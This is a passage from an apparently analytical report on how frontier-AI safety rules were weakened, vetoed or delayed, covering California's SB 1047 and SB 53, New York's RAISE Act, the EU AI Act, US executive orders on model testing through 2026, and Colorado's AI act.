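Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists amended versions up to 22 August. The version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any others likely to perform as well. Developers needed a safety protocol before training any model that did not qualify for an exemption. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the model would not acquire a hazardous capability or that safeguards would prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model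 Division. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. If there was harm or an imminent threat, a court could order the company to delete the model.

Wiener announced the largest set of changes on 15 August. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill. Wiener dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He also removed the threat of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Under the amended bill, the state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it.

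Some duties became stricter over the same months. The April text mentioned third-party audits only "as appropriate", but the bill the California Legislature passed at the end of August required an independent audit every year from 2026. Calvin also lists new rules for auditors, penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresent their findings, and a requirement that companies publish safety protocols they would previously have sent only to the state. The final bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

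Several of the concessions Wiener made in August matched requests that Anthropic had made in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

### Which cuts corrected defects

Companies argued that parts of the early text were unworkable, and on several points they were right. The clearest example is the requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The April definition included all copies and derivatives of a model on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, can't switch off copies on other people's machines. The final text covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

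The April bill also required developers to identify, before training, which tests and results would rule out a hazardous capability. Calvin accepted that testing is often iterative and that a company may not know at the start which tests it will need. The amended bill instead required records of specific tests before release. Another clause would have made developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices, a requirement with little obvious connection to catastrophic risk. Wiener removed it after start-ups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences.

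People who adapt existing models also complained, reasonably, that they could not easily tell when their work would make them responsible for a model somebody else had trained. The August text set a fixed threshold, so anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to adapt a covered model had no duties as its developer.

Whatever its merits, the limit on penalties weakened the rule, which makes it harder to defend as a repair. Calvin presents it as an answer to companies' fear of premature enforcement. But a developer that skipped its safety tests would have paid no civil penalty if no harm followed. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order compliance, but that is slower and, for the company, cheaper.

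### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and argued that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, so we can compare his stated reasons for the veto with what he accepted.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that focusing on the largest models could create a "false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 also sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and its main duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This leaves SB 53 more open to his criticism than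 the bill he vetoed. In the bill's findings, the legislature conceded that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that another law may then be necessary.

He also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in high-risk settings or used sensitive data. SB 53 also applies regardless of setting, but its standards are much lighter, so the objection is weaker against it.

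Adaptability was another concern, and the vetoed bill, SB 1047, was more adaptable than SB 53. It would have required a state agency to update the computing threshold by regulation every year from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, which the legislature would then have to enact.

Newsom's record is more consistent on evidence. He wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state. The resulting working group, co-led by Li, published its report in June 2025, and SB 53's findings cite its principles. In his signing message, quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), Newsom welcomed the new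 law as a source of "state-level oversight".

His message had also called for consequences that were "clear and enforceable" and severe for bad actors. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the cap for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered newly trained models only if their training used more than $100 million of computing. But SB 53's penalties do not depend on harm, so the state can act earlier. It can penalize a company for failing to report an incident or for breaking its own published safety framework.

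SB 53 left out the expensive parts of the earlier bill, which were the yearly audit, the shutdown capability, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on dangerous releases. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes SB 53 as narrower than initial proposals, which included third-party audits and a "kill switch". These cuts suggest that the burden of the duties mattered more to Newsom than the use of a size threshold. A more generous reading is that strict duties based on size were premature in 2024 and disclosure was a sensible way to gather the missing evidence. The texts don't show which reading is right, and another year of progress in AI may also have changed his mind.

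### New York's negotiated rewrite

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, lost provisions in two stages. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Penalties could reach 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and 15% for later violations. The version the legislature passed in June dropped the audit and the employee protections, and capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For a developer with $1 billion of computing costs, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. The June bill still banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk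 of critical harm.

The second stage came after the legislature had voted. A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with the sponsor and legislative leaders, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The governor signs the original bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass the agreed changes in the new year. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she first proposed a complete rewrite that copied SB 53 nearly verbatim, and at first treated it as her best offer.

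Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her as saying she did so "on the basis of this agreement". MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on 27 March that she had also signed the amending bill. That bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed and replaced the June text. It removed the release ban, cut maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

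The amendment also changed who had to comply. The June bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, but the final law's main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. City & State points out that many advanced developers earn little or nothing despite millions or billions in investment, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenues. Revenue is easier to verify than computing costs. Developers below the revenue threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about their models, but a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train a very powerful model without having to publish a safety framework.

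Legislators did win some concessions back. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules without returning to the legislature, which may matter more than any single duty. Gounardes and Bores also obtained small wording changes. New York's developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California's must describe how they "approach" them. City & State counts this as a strengthening, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' framework duties as identical. The law firm also notes that California protects whistleblowers and New York does not, which counts against Gounardes's claim to have passed the country's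 strongest law.

In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Industry pressure is a plausible cause, since the text Hochul first proposed was a law that California had already softened for developers. It may not have been the only cause, because matching laws are cheaper to comply with. Hochul also signed the bill eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, when a text close to California's may have looked safer.

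### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a stronger text than the Commission had proposed, with duties on the providers of all "foundation models", general-purpose models that others build on. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, document their models and register them in an EU database.

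That month more than 150 executives from European companies, including Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had particular influence because their governments saw them as possible rivals to American companies. One of Mistral's founding advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, found that 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. This count doesn't show how the meetings affected what officials did.

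In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish information about their models and would face no sanctions at first. Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of a meeting over the three governments' position, and for some weeks the whole AI Act appeared to be at risk.

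The deal of December 2023 kept binding duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must evaluate the models, run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The deal dropped Parliament's requirement to involve independent experts in testing, and the heavier duties don't cover most models. The three governments got a version of their codes, since providers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply, but providers can be fined for breaking the rules. The maximum fine is higher than the 2% of turnover or €10 million that Parliament had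 proposed for these providers.

Voting rules help explain why the three governments got less than the two governors did. To block a law in the Council, opponents need at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had nearly half the population but were one country short. Parliament also had to agree to any text, and it would not accept one without binding duties. Newsom and Hochul faced no equivalent obstacle because legislators in both states rarely override a veto.

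The table compares the texts. Its "liability" column shows what a public authority could demand beyond a fine and whether each text banned dangerous releases.

| Text | Threshold | Liability and release | Testing | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | 10^26 operations or similar performance | Damages, shutdown or deletion; release ban | Planned before training, repeated after it | As appropriate | 10% of development cost, then 30% |
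| SB 1047, as passed | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Damages and court orders; release ban | Before release | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent risk |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | No release ban | Developer sets its own framework and publishes summaries | None required | $1 million per violation |
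| RAISE Act, March 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Court orders; release ban | Records detailed enough to repeat the tests | Yearly | 5% of computing cost, then 15% |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | As in March | Court orders; release ban | As in March | None required | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended 2026 | As in SB 53 | No release ban | As in SB 53, described "in detail" | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
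| AI Act, Parliament's text, June 2023 | All foundation models | Compliance required before sale | With independent experts | None required | 2% of turnover or €10 million |
| AI Act, final text | All general-purpose models; risk duties above 10^25 operations | Commission can restrict or withdraw models | By the provider, for systemic-risk models | None required | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

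### Evidence on influence

Reports filed with Congress show that AI companies spend more on lobbying than they used to. OpenAI declared about $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and roughly $3 million for 2025, the last full year available. Anthropic's spending rose from about $280,000 to a little over $3 million in the same period. Meta spent around $26 million in 2025, but that covers every subject it lobbied on, from children's safety to tax. These filings leave out lobbying in Sacramento and Albany, where the two state bills changed. California's own reports list the bills a company lobbied on but give a single total for all of them, so neither set of reports shows how much a company spent on a particular amendment.

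Kevin Wei of RAND, a policy research organisation, and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. Cultural capture through status and media capture each came up in 7. The experts worried mainly about absent or weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

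The study is useful for identifying channels of influence, and the prominence of agenda-setting among them is a reminder that much influence comes before any bill exists. It is weak evidence about the effects of those channels because it relies on what seventeen experts believed, and an expert can notice a lobbying campaign without knowing whether it changed a vote.

The best general evidence comes from a study outside AI, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They drew a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for up to four years. On about 60% of the issues, policy did not change at all. Differences in resources accounted for less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The side defending the existing policy was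 in a much stronger position, whoever it was.

Money has a weak effect partly because wealthy organisations often appear on both sides. That was partly true of SB 1047, which had support from Elon Musk and Hollywood's actors' union. The study also began with issues that already had lobbyists, so it can't detect influence that keeps a subject off the agenda. And it mainly measured whether policy changed, whereas in New York the change went ahead and the industry gained a weaker version of it. Lobbying could have a considerable effect on a law's penalties and definitions even if money rarely decides whether the law passes.

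The result about the status quo is probably the more informative one for AI bills. It agrees with veto player theory and implies that opponents of a first AI law have an easier task than its supporters, even if they spend little. Baumgartner and his colleagues would have expected SB 1047 to struggle without knowing anyone's budget. A new law becomes the status quo, but it is less secure until it takes effect. Legislators in Colorado and the EU, for example, rewrote or postponed theirs.

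## Executive orders: how they are made, cut back and revoked

President Biden issued his AI order in October 2023 without a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked it the same way 448 days later. Issuing or revoking an executive order avoids nearly all the veto points that a bill faces, but an order can do less than a statute.

### What an order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies about how to carry out the law. Courts treat such orders as valid unless they violate the Constitution or a statute, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower explains in *Trump’s executive orders can make change*. A president can use one to make agencies test AI models, publish guidance, change what they buy or start writing a regulation. Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but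 the order could not repeal those laws.

Binding a private company is harder, because the president generally needs a power that Congress has already granted. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorized the seizure. A president can set conditions for federal contracts, but these bind only companies that want the contracts.

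An order is hard to challenge directly. *Between Two Fires*, a later paper by Thrower, points out that courts can't review orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis of most lawsuits against agencies, and that few people can show the injury needed to sue. Opponents often wait until an agency acts on the order and then sue the agency.

Presidents rarely write executive orders alone. Drafts normally pass through the Office of Management and Budget and the Justice Department, and the affected agencies bargain over the text. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* discusses a book by Andrew Rudalevige, who found preliminary evidence that orders last longer when agencies deliberate over them longer. But no agency has a veto, because only the president has to agree to an order. Anyone who can reach the president therefore has a chance of stopping one.

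### Order 14110 and its reporting duty

Biden signed Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, on subjects from visas for AI specialists to discrimination in housing. It mainly required AI developers to provide information. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

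The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence and collect information from companies. Critics argued that Congress had never meant the act for continuous oversight of a commercial technology. Supporters replied that the government had long used it to survey industries important to defence, and that advanced AI was one of them. No court settled the question while the order was in force. Even on the supporters' reading, the order required a company to report a dangerous test result but did not stop it from releasing the model.

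In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the act to compel reports. That September the department proposed a regulation requiring the reports every quarter, but it did not finalize the regulation before Biden left office. If it had, Trump's officials would probably have needed a second round of rulemaking to remove the requirement.

Trump had promised during the campaign to cancel the order, and the 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked it along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The practical loss may have been small at first, since outside estimates suggest that few if any models released by then had used more than 10^26 operations. The duty would have mattered more with each later generation of models.

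### What outlived the revocation

Revoking an order ends its instructions but leaves in place whatever agencies have done under it. Trump therefore signed a second order, 14179, on 23 January. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. It also called for an action plan within 180 days.

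The best-known survivor is the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2023 to do much of the testing that Biden's order called for. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the office's main function has remained largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still evaluates frontier models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and had completed more than 40 assessments by the spring of 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that spring to give it access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated their agreements to match Trump's priorities.

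The institute probably survived because companies had agreed to its tests and the department could continue them without an executive order. The tests also suited an administration concerned with national security, whose July 2025 action plan gave the institute a leading role in them. The reporting duty, by contrast, depended on a president willing to use the Defense Production Act against companies that might object.

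The office's position is still insecure. It has no permanent legal standing, and one new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

Other parts of Biden's AI policy survived the revocation of his order. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced his rules on how agencies use AI, but the new version kept chief AI officers and still required testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. The AI diffusion rule on chip exports rested on a separate statute and lasted almost four months after the revocation. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations has lasted longest. California and New York have written it into their frontier AI laws, and the federal FRONTIER Act also uses it.

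### The order of 2 June 2026, from draft to signature

Trump's administration returned to model testing after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that officials were considering a mandatory review of models before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) says some officials publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs.

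The draft that reached the president was much weaker. It would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The scheme was voluntary, and the draft stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on Wednesday 20 May the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. The ceremony never happened. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. The law firm Jones Walker names only Sacks. Both accounts describe private conversations, so it is uncertain how much each man contributed. Trump's public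 explanation was that the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China".

It is also unclear which companies supported the draft. An invitation suggests that the White House expected a company's approval but does not show that the company had endorsed the text. Meta was invited even though its chief executive reportedly lobbied against signing.

For several days the order seemed to have been abandoned. Trump then signed a revised version on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the episode, argues that doing nothing was no longer workable as demands for regulation grew. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft *Politico* had published on 22 May. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive difference, the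 cut from 90 days to 30.

| Stage | Review of models | Longest early access for government | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans before the draft | Reportedly mandatory | Not specified | Officials spoke of an "FDA for AI" |
| Draft for signing on 21 May | Voluntary | 90 days before release to trusted partners | Not authorised |
| Order signed on 2 June | Voluntary | 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not authorised |

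The clause on licensing was already in the draft, so the late calls can't explain it. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the clause only prevents officials from reading that section of the order as authority for a licensing system. Congress could still create one, and a later president could still try.

News reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release. Just Security, a legal affairs site, calls this a mistake, because the period ends when a developer gives the model to trusted partners. Those partners might then have it to themselves for an indefinite time. If a company shared a model with partners 60 days before its public release, the government could get it up to 90 days before the public under the signed order, or up to 150 days before under the draft.

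Both figures are also maximums, and neither version required anything of developers, so a company could offer a week, or nothing, without breaking either one. This makes the cut an odd case of dilution. The move from mandatory to voluntary review was probably the larger retreat, but it happened before any text was public.

Jones Walker reads the cut as evidence that the administration saw the review period as harmful to competitiveness rather than as an important safeguard. In the firm's view, the scheme looks like oversight but includes no power to refuse a release. That seems right about the formal powers. It is less clear that 30 days is too short for the tests, because the order classifies the benchmarking process and outsiders can't tell how long it takes.

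A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on companies. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called its voluntary character a "fiction" and worried that officials would use it to control other aspects of AI development. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks damage to its reputation and extra national security scrutiny.

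Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons. In June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of its models. A developer that saw this might hesitate to decline a request from the same government. But that pressure comes from powers outside the order, and officials can apply it selectively, without publishing a standard that every company must meet.

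After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the threshold is classified, so the government could widen or narrow the scheme without telling the public.

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not publish it, explain how the government would measure models or say when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Officials planned to discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official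 says*). In September it was still secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Secrecy may be justified for tests of offensive cyber capabilities, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether companies are complying.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that they agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions on safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

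Biden had obtained similar promises before he signed Order 14110. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, pledged to let outsiders test their models before release. The 2026 accord uses the language of corporate auditing, and an outside auditor might find problems that a company would rather keep private. But the accord's audits are optional, whereas Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, depending on whether it is willing to bring a case and on exactly what the company promised.

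Trump signed Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, the same day. It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The order is an example of what a president can change alone. It applies to documents that agencies write, but does not change the wording of statutes or impose duties on companies.

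The Super Intelligence Force may matter more. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that Trump announced this task force on 4 October in a social media post that linked it to the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. A reported charter names three vice chairs, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Sacks, who had helped stop the May signing, is an outside participant.

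The force has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible effects of too much regulation. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, a month into the new Congress. The charter also reportedly proposes studying whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. Such a requirement would partly restore the mandatory reporting that Trump ended in 2025, though it would cover incidents rather than training runs.

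A recommendation would not create the duty. Trump would need a new statute or an existing one to rely on, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would lead to concrete protections. Both were promoting their own bills, but some research supports Trahan's point about durability.

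### How long executive orders last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, a group of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. In her setting, an order "dies" when a president revokes it. A common form of the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the risk that a president revokes an order at age t, given that it has lasted until then, and h₀(t) is the risk for a reference order. Each x records a feature of the order, such as whether the president's opponents controlled part of Congress when it was issued, and each b measures how strongly that feature is associated with revocation. If exp(b₁) were 0.5, orders with the first feature would have half the risk at every age as otherwise identical orders without it.

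Thrower found that orders last longer when presidents issue them while in conflict with Congress. She attributes this to the orders' higher quality and the wider consensus behind them. Presidents who expect resistance may write more moderate orders, which their successors have less reason to revoke. She also reported that the risk of revocation was lower for orders with a firm basis in statute and higher under presidents of the opposing party.

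A later study, *Executive Action that Lasts*, extended the data to January 2021 and nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents revoked about a quarter of them. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Presidents less often revoked orders that moved, released or assigned government property or staff (21%, compared with 30% of other orders), because cancelling them does not easily undo their effects.

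The general directions of Thrower's estimates are more reliable than any particular number. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders at once, many of them long obsolete. Those orders make up about 23% of the revocations in her data, and her main results weaken without them. The later study also found that small changes in how researchers specified survival models changed the results considerably.

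| Feature | Usual effect on an order's life | Order 14110 | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition controls part of Congress at signing | Longer | Yes, Republicans held the House | No |
| Firm basis in statute | Longer | Disputed use of the Defense Production Act | No specific statute for the testing scheme |
| Next president from the other party | Shorter | Yes | Unknown until January 2029 |
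| Effects that are hard to reverse | Longer | Mostly absent | Mostly absent |

Order 14110 fits the pattern only partly. A divided Congress favoured its survival, but the next president opposed it and its duties were easy to reverse. Historical averages would have implied roughly a 15% chance of revocation in the next term. By election night revocation was nearly certain, because the winner had promised it. The averages include thousands of routine orders on subjects such as public land and federal pay, so they probably understate the risk to an order that becomes a campaign issue.

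Orders 14179 and 14434 and the June order are too recent to test the theory, because the president who signed them is still in office. *Between Two Fires* found that presidents are less likely to amend or revoke orders when they face an opposing Congress or strong public disapproval. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues' roundup for that month, so Trump will face an opposing Congress from January 2027. On this evidence, he will then be somewhat less likely to amend or revoke orders.

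However, we may not learn much about the June order from whether it formally survives. It could stay in force for years while companies ignore the framework or the NSA designates hardly any models, and researchers would still count it as lasting. Their data also begin when a president signs an order, so they would not show the loss of 60 days of possible access between the May draft and the June order.

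## Delay and replacement between enactment and enforcement

An executive order usually binds agencies from the day the president signs it. Statutes that regulate companies tend to take effect later, so that companies can prepare and officials can write the detailed rules. Colorado's 2024 AI act was due to take effect more than 20 months after the governor signed it, and the EU allowed two years before most of its duties on high-risk systems. Both sets of duties missed their original start dates, and Colorado's never took effect.

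### Why the gap is a weak point

The costs of a new rule become concrete before its benefits do. Once a law has passed, companies and their lawyers work out which products it covers and what compliance will cost. Nobody has yet received a notice or overturned an automated rejection under it, so nobody stands to lose a protection they already use. Governments can also discover costs of their own. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, worried about what the 2024 act would cost the state and local governments as well as businesses.

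Supporters may also turn to other issues while companies keep lobbying. Legislators have other bills to write, and advocates have to campaign again for a law that has already passed.

Many AI rules state a goal and leave the method to standards or guidance to be written between enactment and enforcement. If that work runs late, companies can fairly complain that they don't know how to comply, and the officials responsible for the lateness have their own reasons to agree.

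Postponing a statute takes the same formal votes as repealing it, but legislators have to agree on much less. Those who want repeal, those who want a narrower law and those who only want clearer guidance can all vote for a later date. They don't have to settle what the law should require or tell voters that a protection was a mistake. The law's defenders usually benefit from deadlock, because the law stands if nobody agrees on a change, but deadlock helps them less if they fear that a chaotic start would discredit the law.

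A longer gap exposes a rule to more attempts to weaken it before anyone has to obey it. If the yearly risk of gutting is 25%, as in the earlier illustration, a rule postponed by 16 months has a 68% chance (0.75^(16/12)) of reaching its new start date intact. Supporters might still accept that risk if they think starting on time without standards would be riskier.

### Colorado's 2024 act and its reluctant governor

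Colorado's legislators passed Senate Bill 24-205 in four weeks. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader in the state Senate, introduced it on 10 April 2024, and both chambers approved the final text on 8 May. The act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially affect a consequential decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job, a loan or medical care. It required developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which broadly meant unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour a protected group.

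A company that followed specified steps would benefit from a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. These steps were probably the expensive part of complying. Deployers needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, and according to HR Dive, they had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a modification.

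Rodriguez had worked with Connecticut's James Maroney on matching bills so that Colorado would not act alone, but Governor Ned Lamont's veto threat stopped the Connecticut version, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis's administration asked Rodriguez to turn his bill into a task force, and he refused. The attorney general's office, by contrast, complained that the bill contained too few safeguards.

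Polis signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations" and warned of a "complex compliance regime". The late start date made signing easier because, as he had told reporters, it would leave "ample time" for improvements (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Rodriguez may therefore have needed the delay to get any law at all, but it also gave opponents almost two years to change the law.

The campaign to change Colorado's AI act began within a month. In a letter of 13 June (State of Colorado, 2024), Governor Polis, the law's author Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce it, promised to revise the act before it took effect and said they "remain open to delays". They proposed to narrow the definition of AI, concentrate on developers instead of small businesses that use their software, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. The letter gave companies little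 reason to hurry to pay for compliance programmes.

### The special session of August 2025

Legislators struggled to agree on the promised revision. *Colorado's AI Act*, by Simon, recounts how a bill to amend the act failed in the regular session of 2025, and how Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the original law, blocked a last-minute delay in May with a filibuster. Polis then called legislators back in August, mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget, and added the AI law to their agenda.

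Legislators had four competing bills to consider. Two would have repealed nearly all of the law, one would have limited it to employment and public safety, and Rodriguez's bill would have replaced it with disclosure duties. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios analysis that Simon cites.

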